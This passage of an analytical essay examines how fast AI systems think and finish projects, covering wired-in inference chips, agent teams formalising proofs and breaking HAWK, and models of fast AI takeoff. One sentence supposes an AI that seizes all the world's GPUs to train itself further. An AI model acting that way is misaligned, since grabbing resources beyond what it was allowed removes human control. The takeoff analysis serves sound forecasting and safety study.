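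A thousand steps may even be more than a purpose-built circuit needs. A circuit can add a thousand inputs in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. The notes set aside the computation by which a neuron "decides" whether to fire, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in a row.

The claim is much weaker as a description of machines that anyone can buy. A thousand clock cycles of an A100 last 0.7 microseconds, less than a sixth of the time it needs for its smallest matrix multiplication. The notes refer to "current hardware", but the argument uses only the switching speed of current transistors. It assumes that those transistors could be arranged in a circuit that does what a brain does, and nobody has designed such a circuit. Yudkowsky and Soares present the figure as a bound on what is physically possible,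 not as a forecast. The bound is plausible, but it is unproven because nobody knows the brain's algorithm well enough to count its longest chain of steps.

### Programs in ten milliseconds

In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), the pseudonymous writer Gwern considers how much faster existing models could run. The starting point is a demonstration in which a Cerebras machine ran a Llama model with 70 billion weights at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in about 1.5 seconds. Gwern lists ten ways to cut the wait and guesses that together they might reduce it to 10 milliseconds, the time a virtual reality headset takes to redraw its picture.

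Several of Gwern's methods reduce the number of tokens. Designers could create a programming language with a standard library so large that a whole program fits into a few tokens, or train a model to do in a few passes what now takes a long chain of reasoning. Other methods shrink the network by removing weights or merging several layers into one wide layer. The rest change the hardware, using faster clocks with aggressive cooling, chips that compute with light, or chips with the model's weights built into the circuit. The most radical proposal would retrain the model into a tangle of logic gates with no separate layers.

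Gwern's target requires a 150-fold gain, and it isn't clear that the methods can be combined to achieve it. If the original task took 1.5 seconds of continuous writing, it produced about 2,250 tokens. A chip that wrote 17,000 tokens a second would still take 130 milliseconds to produce them, so the text would also have to be 13 times shorter to reach the target of 10 milliseconds. Shorter reasoning is often less accurate. Gwern suggests recovering some of the lost accuracy by running ten copies and picking the best answer, which works well mainly where a program can check the answers. Gwern also doubts that anyone would need complicated programs so quickly.

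### Weights in the wiring

In February 2026 the Toronto startup Taalas introduced the HC1, a chip with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, built into its circuits. Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that it generates 17,000 tokens a second for each user. At that speed, one pass through the model takes 59 microseconds, during which an A100 could complete only 13 of its smallest matrix multiplications. *LIMINAL*, which mostly considered much larger models, had concluded that exceeding 10,000 tokens a second would require new algorithms as well as better hardware.

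The HC1 is fast because it doesn't have to fetch its weights. Ljubisa Bajic, the chief executive of Taalas, told The Next Platform that one transistor both stores a four-bit weight and multiplies by it (*Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, 2026). The chip therefore comes closer to the brain's arrangement, in which each connection holds its own strength. It also doesn't need large batches to be economical, unlike the GPUs that SemiAnalysis tested.

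The drawback is that a finished chip can run only the model it was built for, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). To support a new model, Taalas needs to change only two of the chip's more than 100 layers, which takes about two months. The first chip also stored most of its weights in 3 bits each, which made its answers somewhat worse than the same model's answers on a GPU. In August 2026 AMD (2026) agreed to buy the company and said it would combine the technology with its own GPUs.

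A model's keys and values for the current conversation can't go into the wiring because they change with every token, so they need ordinary writable memory. Pai (2026), in *Ankhdjet*, calls this cache "the one block no amount of area converts into masks" (masks are the stencils used to print a chip). Taalas measured its 17,000 tokens a second with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. A programming agent with a prompt of 140,000 tokens would make much heavier demands on that memory.

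### Area, distance and money

The oldest objection to such chips is their size. In the discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every weight in a network its own multiplier. An H100 has about 564,000 multipliers, so a model with 175 billion weights would need 310,000 times as much silicon, or about 250 square metres. The engineer thought this system could run a million times as fast as a brain, but that nobody would build it because slower systems that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon.

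Erdil replied that signals take time to cross so much silicon. A machine with 10^15 multipliers, roughly as many as the brain has connections, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes about 1/300,000 of a second to travel a kilometre, which would limit a clock shared by the whole machine to roughly 300 kilohertz. The engineer had assumed the brain runs at one kilohertz, so the gain would be 300-fold rather than a millionfold. The engineer answered that separate chips could each keep a fast clock and pass results along optical links. Erdil pointed out that the signals' travel time would still delay each token.

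Erdil's objection is a serious one for a brain-sized machine, but less so for a language model. The 250 square metres of silicon would form a square 16 metres across. Even if a signal crossed the whole square after each of 96 layers, light would need only about 5 microseconds per token. That leaves room for nearly 200,000 tokens a second, more than 20,000 times the human rate. (Real wires are slower than light, and the arithmetic takes time too.)

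Fixed weights also need far less area than general multipliers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, designed a way to wire in gpt-oss-120b, though they have not built the chips. A four-bit weight can take only 16 values. Instead of multiplying each of 2,880 inputs by its own weight, their circuit brings together all the inputs that share a value, adds them up and multiplies once:

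*a**x*₁ + *a**x*₂ + … + *a**x*ₙ = *a*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ)

The pattern of metal wires then holds the weights, and most of the chip can be the same for every part of the model. The whole model fits on 16 chips with a total area of 0.013 square metres. The design also cuts the one-off cost from more than $6 billion, nearly all of it for masks, to $184 million. Each later weight update would cost about $44 million. For a model with a trillion weights, the estimated one-off cost is $462 million.

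The design is much less impressive for a single user. Its total of 249,960 tokens a second is shared among up to 216 texts, so each gets about 1,160. The chips must exchange partial results several times within a layer, and a pass takes about 24 microseconds per layer, compared with less than 2 on the HC1, which holds the whole model on one chip. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) identifies the delay between chips, an obstacle GPUs also face, as more important than bandwidth for large models.

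Taalas plans to spread large models over many chips by giving each chip its own layers, which reduces exchanges between chips. DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion weights, would need about 84 chips at the HC1's density, or 34 at the 20 billion weights per chip planned for the next generation. If each transfer between chips took a microsecond and each of R1's 61 layers took as long as a layer of the small Llama, 84 chips would generate about 5,000 tokens a second. This optimistic guess is 600 times the human rate.

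| Case | Time per token | Tokens per second | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's efficient A100s | 20 ms | 50 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, as sold | 9.7 ms | 103 | 12 |
| Wired-in gpt-oss-120b, design by Liu and colleagues | 0.86 ms | 1,160 | 140 |
| Steinhardt's estimate for hundreds of A100s | 0.7 ms | 1,400 | 170 |
| Taalas HC1, small Llama model | 59 µs | 17,000 | 2,000 |
| The 10,000-fold claim | 12 µs | 83,000 | 10,000 |
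| A100 clock rate divided by firing rate | 0.017 µs | 59 million | 7 million |

### What is left of the comparison

The ratio of clock rate to firing rate is wrong as an estimate of how fast existing AIs think. It is off by a factor of more than half a million for the leading model in the table, and by several thousand even for a chip designed only for speed.

The claim that human-quality thought could run 10,000 times faster on today's transistors is unproven. The HC1 comes within a factor of five of that speed, so objections based on hardware alone look weaker than they did in 2024. But it runs a model far less capable than a person at most intellectual work, and a mind that matched people might need many more steps for each thought.

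The more modest version of the claim is still true. Electronics are not limited to the pace of human thought, and a fixed network can run hundreds or thousands of times faster than its owners usually run it. At the HC1's speed, 50,000 tokens of reasoning would take three seconds instead of eight minutes. Whether a leading model ever runs that fast depends on whether its developer is willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips for a model it may replace within the year.

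## Do AI systems finish whole projects faster than people?

For anyone waiting on a piece of work, what counts is the time from start to finish. In 2026 AI systems finished projects in days that specialists had expected to take years. Faster thinking explains only part of this. A company can also put many agents on one job, and agents don't stop for nights, weekends or holidays. Compared with one person who has to do the same amount of thinking,

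calendar speed-up = *s* × *n* × *h*

Here *s* is the speed-up factor of a single agent, *n* is the average number of agents at work, and *h* is the ratio of their working hours to a person's. A system that never stops works 8,760 hours a year and a person works about 2,000, so *h* can reach about 4.4. The formula gives an upper limit because it leaves out time lost when agents wait or repeat each other's work.

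### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In August 2026 a team of agents running on Anthropic's Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had already published a proof in 1995, and the agents formalised it by rewriting it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A formal proof is far longer than an ordinary one, because it can't skip the steps that mathematicians find obvious and must include any earlier results that nobody has formalised yet.

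Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of AI agents formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them which parts to do first. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics, and their only line of Lean was the statement of the theorem.

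The agents produced about six billion tokens with a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which writes 62 tokens a second. One agent at that speed would have needed about three years. To finish in 11 days, the team must have kept about a hundred streams of text going at once. (That is at the high end of "dozens", so the internal model may have been faster than Fable 5.1.) A person thinking at the usual estimate of 500 tokens a minute would need 200,000 hours for six billion tokens, or a hundred working years. The three sources of saved time multiply to

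7.5 × 100 × 4.4 = 3,300

The number of agents therefore mattered much more than the speed of each one. The total of 3,300 is not a measured speed advantage over mathematicians, who would surely need far fewer than six billion tokens.

The nearest human comparison is a project at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem, funded from October 2024 to September 2029. Those five years are about 165 times as long as the agents' 11 days, but the projects have different aims. In this phase, the Imperial team plans to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s and assume those results, whereas the agents assumed nothing. But the Imperial team also writes general, readable mathematics that others can build on, and the agents saved some of the time by making a rougher product. They proved only the special cases they needed, and about two in five of the theorem statements inside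 their proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another file.

The 11-day figure also leaves out some of the effort. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had designed for such projects. The agents could also build on Mathlib, a large community library of formal mathematics, and they adapted 106 files from the Imperial project and another human project.

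### Why a proof divides so well

Prove2Me keeps a map of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent picks an open statement and tries to prove it from the statements it depends on. Lean can check that proof even if nobody has proved those statements yet, as long as they are worded exactly. One agent can therefore prove A from B while another is still working on B, so the work doesn't have to follow the logical order of the theorems. This is rarely possible in other research; a drug company, for example, can't test a molecule before its chemists have found it.

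Agents on such a project also need little discussion, because each formal statement is a very well-defined input and Lean automatically accepts or rejects each proof. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must treat each other as long-lived colleagues with no clear hierarchy.

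In the Fermat run, agents wrote proofs before other agents had proved the statements those proofs relied on. Two of the deepest parts, Ribet's level lowering and the main step of Wiles's argument, remained unproved until the end. At 10 pm on the eleventh day, an agent proved the last missing statement. Within seconds, all the proofs that depended on it were complete, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem itself.

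Some work still had to happen in sequence. Someone had to choose the statements before anyone could prove them, and a false statement wasted all the work that relied on it. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, but some errors got through. At 10:10 am on the ninth day, an agent found a false statement, and the team corrected it and finished that branch of the proof by 12:54 pm. After the run, the Anthropic team had to recompile all the pieces together because Prove2Me had checked each one separately.

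The agents finished individual parts of the project much faster than they expected. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three more weeks for a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening. They had estimated "weeks" for another step, which one agent finished in 2 hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. The agents may have based their estimates on human experience, but nobody timed a mathematician on the same steps.

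Anthropic later repeated the project with a much larger team. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents using an early version of that model reproduced the formal proof. This is probably the run that *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports as taking 30 hours, about nine times as fast as the first. If the "dozens" of agents in the first run numbered fewer than a hundred, the team grew more than tenfold, so speed increased by a smaller factor than the number of agents. That fits a parallel penalty, though the model and tools had also changed.

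A project led by researchers at Tsinghua University gives a more direct measurement. Their system, FormaTheoria, formalised four theorems that form part of the classification of finite simple groups, a result about the building blocks of symmetry. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the proof contained 30,298 statements and that the longest chain of statements that each depended on the one before was 458 long. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for those it depended on, an unlimited number of agents could work at most 66 times as fast as one. In practice, running independent tasks side by side made the system 4.2 times as fast as running them one after another. Changes that might affect the whole project still went through one at a time. By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 4.2 means that no more than 24 per cent of the work was strictly sequential. The share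 may be much smaller, because the number of tasks running at once also limits the gain.

FormaTheoria took about seven months, from January to August 2026. Fifteen people had earlier spent six years formalising one of the four theorems, the Feit–Thompson theorem.

### The classification in 24 days and HAWK in 60 hours

The company Axiom Math formalised the whole classification, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Nobody has formalised the whole classification by hand, so the six years for Feit–Thompson are the closest human comparison.

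People did more in this project than in the Fermat run. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors, and the team gave the agents a blueprint to start from. The formal proof had to depart from the published one in 34 noteworthy places, the most serious of which required a new result in group theory.

The attack on HAWK required agents to find the main argument themselves, which neither Fermat nor the classification did. HAWK is a method for signing digital messages that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that several agents running on Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited. For the smallest version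 of HAWK, this cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38.

Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours, spread over a week, and cost roughly $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, worked with the agents and mostly managed the project. Using several agents helped because one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

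The almost 300-fold difference between two years and the time the attack took is a poor measure of speed, because the reviewers did not work on HAWK around the clock and nobody knows how many hours they spent looking for this weakness. According to the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics and extends tools that cryptographers already knew. A human expert with a free month might have found it too. If so, the agents' main advantage was that they were available to work on a problem that experts had little time for.

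| Project | Time | Agents | Role of people | Nearest human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, first run | 11 days | Dozens | Occasional advice on priorities | Five years of funding for a project with a different goal |
| Four theorems, FormaTheoria | 7 months | Several tasks at once | Judged doubtful cases | 15 people, six years, for one of the four |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 24 days | Dozens | Staff directed the work | None for the whole proof |
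| Attack on HAWK | 60 hours | Several | One researcher | Two years of review had missed it |

### Agents and people on the same clock

None of these projects gave people and agents the same task under the same conditions, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, did so on a smaller scale in its 2024 study RE-Bench. The study used seven AI research tasks, such as making a program run faster on a chip, and 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them. When both groups had two hours, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high.

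The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts, but they made worse use of extra time. Those models are now two years old, and newer agents that keep making progress for 11 days clearly have less of this weakness. The study still shows why a speed-up factor for finished work needs a stated task length, because on the same seven tasks the agents were ahead or behind depending on the time limit.

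In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. The early-2025 tools were much weaker than today's, so the result is a poor guide to 2026. But it shows that a tool can write code far faster than a person and still delay the work, because someone has to instruct it, wait for it and correct it.

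METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is easy to mistake for a measure of speed. To find it, METR records how long skilled people take on a range of tasks and how often a model succeeds on them. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of eight hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The formula leaves out the model's own working time, which might be ten minutes or three days, so a later model with twice the horizon could be slower.

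Estimating time saved from a time horizon also requires knowing at least how long the model takes and how long it takes to check the result. Suppose the model spends one hour on a task that takes a person eight hours, a person needs two hours to check each attempt, and each attempt independently has a 50% chance of failing. Getting a correct result takes two attempts on average, or six hours. The model works eight times as fast as the person, but the job gets done only 1.3 times as fast. If an automatic test replaced the human check and took no time, the average would fall to two hours. Programming and formal proof often have such tests, which helps explain why so many of the most striking cases come from these fields.

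### Waiting for people and experiments

The Anthropic researchers behind the HAWK attack also had Claude look for weaknesses in AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. In about a week, the model found a faster attack on a simplified version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct. They couldn't test it by running it, as they could with the HAWK attack, because it requires an impossible amount of data. They weren't cryptographers, so experts might have been quicker. Even if the model had found the attack instantly, finding and checking it would have taken only about a fifth less time.

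Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validation as the new bottleneck in science, and a survey suggests that many scientists have encountered it. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues asked 637 scientists how AI had changed their work. The scientists said it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. At that rate, work that used to fill a 40-hour week takes about 33 hours, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. The scientists put most of the saved time back into research.

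About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that for 44 per cent the main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time with AI, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The figures are self-reported, and the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. A growing backlog is also a sign that AI produces ideas quickly, so it is a problem only if some of the untested ideas are worth testing.

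People also stay involved when they use ChatGPT. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. After about a third of requests, the scientists came back and asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output, and they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. An agent that answers in one minute instead of ten saves little time if the scientist doesn't read the answer until the next morning.

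Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) uses an economic model to explore how much faster research could go if AI took over everything except the physical work. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), current AI would about double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical stage would multiply it by up to 15 or 16. Anthropic's researchers present these figures as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts. They also found that scientists hardly used Claude for the 20% of tasks that AI is least able to do, a group that includes most physical work.

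Research that depends on living things involves more waiting. AI can propose new drug molecules in large numbers, but the clinical trials that test them still take years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A biomedical researcher may also wait 12 to 18 months for a grant before experiments begin, according to Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. Suppose a project takes 48 months, with 15 spent waiting for a grant, 24 on experiments, and 9 on reading, analysis and writing. If agents do the last part ten times as fast as people, the project takes 39.9 months, and if they do it ten thousand times as fast, it still takes about 39.

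## What does the record imply for arguments that takeoff will be fast?

Fast machine researchers would probably spend less time waiting on physical processes in AI research than in most sciences, because its experiments run on computers, its product is software, and it needs no cell cultures or clinical trials. AI research is also the field that matters most for a takeoff, since the usual argument for a fast one is that AI systems will take over the work of improving AI. Depending on the version of the argument, each improvement might help with the next by making the AI researchers think faster, think better or become more numerous. The slow growth of clock speeds since 2004 counts only against the versions that require faster thinking.

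### Which arguments need faster thinking

The speed explosion, in which successive doublings take four years in total, requires serial speed to keep rising. Leading language models became about 12 times as fast between 2023 and 2026, and wiring a model into a chip might bring another large gain. But a one-time gain doesn't start an explosion, because each doubling has to make the next one quicker to reach. Chips haven't shown that pattern in the last twenty years.

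| Argument | What has to keep growing | Needs rising serial speed? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed explosion | The speed of a single chain of steps | Yes | Clock rates, delays between chips |
| Better algorithms | What a given amount of computing can do | No | Ideas get harder to find, experiments take computing power |
| More artificial researchers | The number of copies at work | No | The parallel penalty |
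| More chips | The output of chip factories | No | The time needed to build factories and chips |

Takeoff within days or hours is a separate matter, because any training it requires would have to finish in that time. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimates how far an AI could get, assuming that training a human-level system takes between 10^24 and 10^26 operations and that each further level takes ten times as many as the last. At the time, the world's million or so high-end GPUs could together perform about 10^26 operations a day. An AI that somehow seized all of them would not quite complete one further level in a week on the higher estimate, and might complete three on the lower. The world has far more chips now, so the numbers are out of date, but the reasoning still holds because a training run takes just as long however quickly the researchers think.

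The bound on full retraining does not limit every kind of progress, because developers can also improve a model without repeating its longest stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text before further training), but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

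### What ten thousand copies are worth

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling all the inputs to research need not double progress. A car company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make twice as many cars by repeating what it already does, but a research organisation that repeats its work ends up with two copies of one discovery. Trammell calls the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine work a missing parameter in models of technological development.

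A toy model shows how much depends on it. Let *N* copies of a researcher work at *s* times human speed, and let

progress = *N*^λ × *s*

The exponent λ (lambda) expresses the parallel penalty. At λ = 1 there is no penalty, and at λ = 0 a second researcher adds nothing. With λ = 0.4, ten thousand copies make about 40 times as much progress as one. Doubling the number of copies increases progress by 32 per cent, while doubling their speed doubles it.

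An owner of chips can run fewer copies at a higher speed, and in the model, whether this increases progress depends on λ. On Jacob Steinhardt's terms, *k*³ copies can be exchanged for one copy that runs *k*² times as fast. This multiplies progress by *k*^(2−3λ), so the exchange increases progress if λ is below 2/3. SemiAnalysis measured a much worse trade-off. A chip that could serve about 236 users at 25 tokens a second each could not quite serve one user at 260 tokens a second. Speed rose about tenfold, but the number of streams of text fell by a factor of about 300, so this exchange increases progress only if λ is below about 0.41.

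| λ | Progress from 10,000 copies, relative to one | Effect of about 10 times the speed, Steinhardt's terms | Same, terms measured by SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16 | × 3.5 | × 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 40 | × 2.5 | × 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 100 | × 1.8 | × 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 630 | × 0.9 | × 0.2 |
| 1 | 10,000 | × 0.3 | × 0.03 |

Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 offers a milder trade-off between copies and speed. A customer with a fixed budget can run a fifth as many copies at up to 2.5 times the speed, which is a net gain in the toy model if λ is below 0.57.

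This is only an illustration, since a real λ would change between ten workers and ten million, and would differ between kinds of work. Copies of one AI model may have similar ideas, which would make their penalty larger than a human team's, but they can also share what they know faster than people can, which would make it smaller. The illustration also leaves out experiments, where a fast researcher may have to wait as long for a result as a slow one.

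Published values of λ are scarce. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets it at about 0.5 for coding work in its main model, which makes 10,000 programmers worth one programmer working 100 times as fast. Ray Solomonoff assumed 1 in his equations and suspected that machines would do better. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) doubts that Anthropic could have matched the help it now gets from AI "by hiring any number of people". If so, no constant λ above zero describes a human laboratory, because with any such λ, enough extra people would eventually match that help.

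The two Fermat runs give a rough estimate of λ for agents. If the "dozens" of agents in the first run numbered between 36 and 100, the second run had 10 to 28 times as many and finished about nine times as fast, which implies a λ between 0.65 and 0.95. This estimate is probably too high, because the second run also used a better model and a formal proof divides into separate tasks unusually well.

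### Better algorithms

Better algorithms help with the next improvement by making artificial researchers cheaper. Economists often describe the growth of knowledge with an equation of this form:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, meaning how much a given amount of computing can do, *E* is the research effort, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then *A*^(λ−β), which rises as long as λ is greater than β, even though the chips have not improved and no researcher thinks any faster. Forethought, a research organisation, calls this runaway growth a software intelligence explosion.

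Serial speed still makes the condition easier to meet. By Ege Erdil's rule, a model a quarter of the size writes twice as fast. If the smaller model is just as capable, the same chips can write four times as much text by running twice as many copies at twice the speed. With λ = 0.4, that raises effective research effort by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.7 if the whole gain went to extra copies. Growth would then accelerate for any β below 0.7, rather than only for β below 0.4 as with extra copies alone. This is the favourable case, because not every better algorithm is a smaller model.

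### *AI 2027* and the models that followed

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, relies on both the speed and the number of AI workers. In March 2027 of the scenario, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a coding model, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. By September it has 300,000 copies of a stronger model, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, or about a year's thinking every week. The first workforce makes algorithms improve only four times as fast as people alone would, and the second about 50 times. In both cases, bottlenecks in the scenario, such as limited computing power for experiments, cancel most of the benefit of the extra labour.

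The speeds in the scenario no longer look far-fetched. Fable 5.2 writes 12 times as fast as a person thinks, and up to 31 times as fast in fast mode, which is about the 30 that the scenario gives for March 2027. The comparison is loose because the scenario's figure is for programming work and Fable's is for tokens. In the toy model with λ = 0.4, the 50,000 programmers count as 76, so their number contributes somewhat more than their 30-fold speed.

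The same forecasters later became more cautious. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the models behind the scenario and put full automation of coding about three to five years later than they had. Much of the delay came from expecting less help from AI before that point. In the new model, AI takes over coding tasks one at a time as computing power and algorithms improve. Tasks can replace each other only slightly, so those that still need people limit how much the automated ones help. The model then applies the exponent of 0.5 to the combined coding labour, before accounting for the computing power that experiments need.

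By November 2026 the forecasters had returned to shorter timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds because an outside estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress put AI's contribution about five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

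Fixed delays slow progress less in this model than in the speed explosion, where the time needed to build chips soon limits the pace. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the latest version of the model to test a rule that companies must wait before using each new AI model for research. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37. Research continues during the wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly weaker.

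The forecast is far more sensitive to how quickly AI acquires judgment. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) alters the model so that AI improves slowly at judging whether a good test result will be useful in practice, which is the part of research that is hardest to check. In the baseline, this skill rises by half a standard deviation for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, and AI that outdoes the top human experts arrives in February 2029. If the skill instead rises by three standard deviations a year, as in the original model, such AI arrives in June 2027, 20 months earlier, with no change in how fast the machines think.

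### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, and they always have fewer chips than they want. Critics of fast takeoff apply Amdahl's law to the time researchers spend waiting for these experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* is an interview study about a future in which machines already do all AI research. It draws on earlier work that identifies computing power as a major source of progress.

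How tight the bottleneck is depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes that the pace of algorithmic progress is

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where "compute" is the computing power for experiments. Labour is measured as "serial labour acceleration". A value of 4 means that AI helps a company as much as having every employee work at four times the normal speed, meetings included. Greenblatt considers growing the staff fourfold much less useful, which is the parallel penalty again.

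Fourfold labour with the same experiments makes algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, so overall progress is

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 = 1.75

times as fast. Doubling it takes a labour factor of 5.3. The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt regards 0.7 or 0.3 for labour as somewhat plausible too. With 0.7 the required factor drops to 3.7, and with 0.3 it climbs to 21.

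Estimates of what it takes to double the pace therefore differ by a factor of more than ten:

| Estimate | Labour factor needed | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa (2026) | 3.5 | Research only, without larger training runs |
| Redwood Research | 5.3 | Algorithms and larger training runs |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understands it | About 8 | Overall AI progress |
| Cotra | About 10 | Also that ideas have become harder to find after months of fast progress |
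| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40 | Ten times the fourfold gain that its staff reported |

Greenblatt is very sceptical of Anthropic's figure, if the staff's "productivity" means anything like serial labour acceleration.

The formula puts no ceiling on algorithmic progress, but progress grows much more slowly than labour. In the toy model with λ = 0.4, ten thousand copies at human speed are worth 40 researchers, and 40^0.55 is 7.6, so ten thousand times the labour would make algorithms improve less than eight times as fast. Progress also grows more slowly than speed. If the September workforce in *AI 2027* ran at 12 times human speed instead of 50, each copy would be more than four times slower, but the formula would cut its algorithmic progress by a factor of only about 2.2.

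One reply to the objection draws on Anthropic's records, which show that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this figure to test how strict one bottleneck is. Suppose programmers used to spend half their time on code, and code is worthless without a matching amount of thinking, planning and discussion. Even instant coding would then have only doubled the time for that other work, so programmers would have written at most twice as much code. Output rose eightfold, so the two kinds of work can't be strict complements. Kwa found that an eightfold rise implies researchers are about 2.8 times as productive, almost regardless of how well one kind of work replaces the other.

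This figure exceeds the twofold limit that Amdahl's law would set, because the law assumes people keep doing the same mix of work. When code takes less effort to produce, researchers can choose projects that use more of it. Kwa's best guess is lower, at about 2.5, because AI may write longer programs for the same purpose and people may ask for code that is barely worth having. One correction for program length, which Kwa calls sketchy, lowers the result to around 2. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The test also concerns coding and other office work, so it provides little evidence about a shortage of chips.

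Companies can ease the shortage of computing power by buying more. According to Kwa, computing power is tripling every year, and in Greenblatt's formula that growth alone makes research 1.6 times as fast. If computing power grew eightfold in two years and labour became 3.5 times as productive, research would go 5.1 times as fast. With that kind of growth, the shortage would slow a takeoff but not stop it, at least while factories and power stations keep up. Faster researchers can also design smaller experiments that need less computing power, though nobody knows how many discoveries made on small models carry over to large ones.

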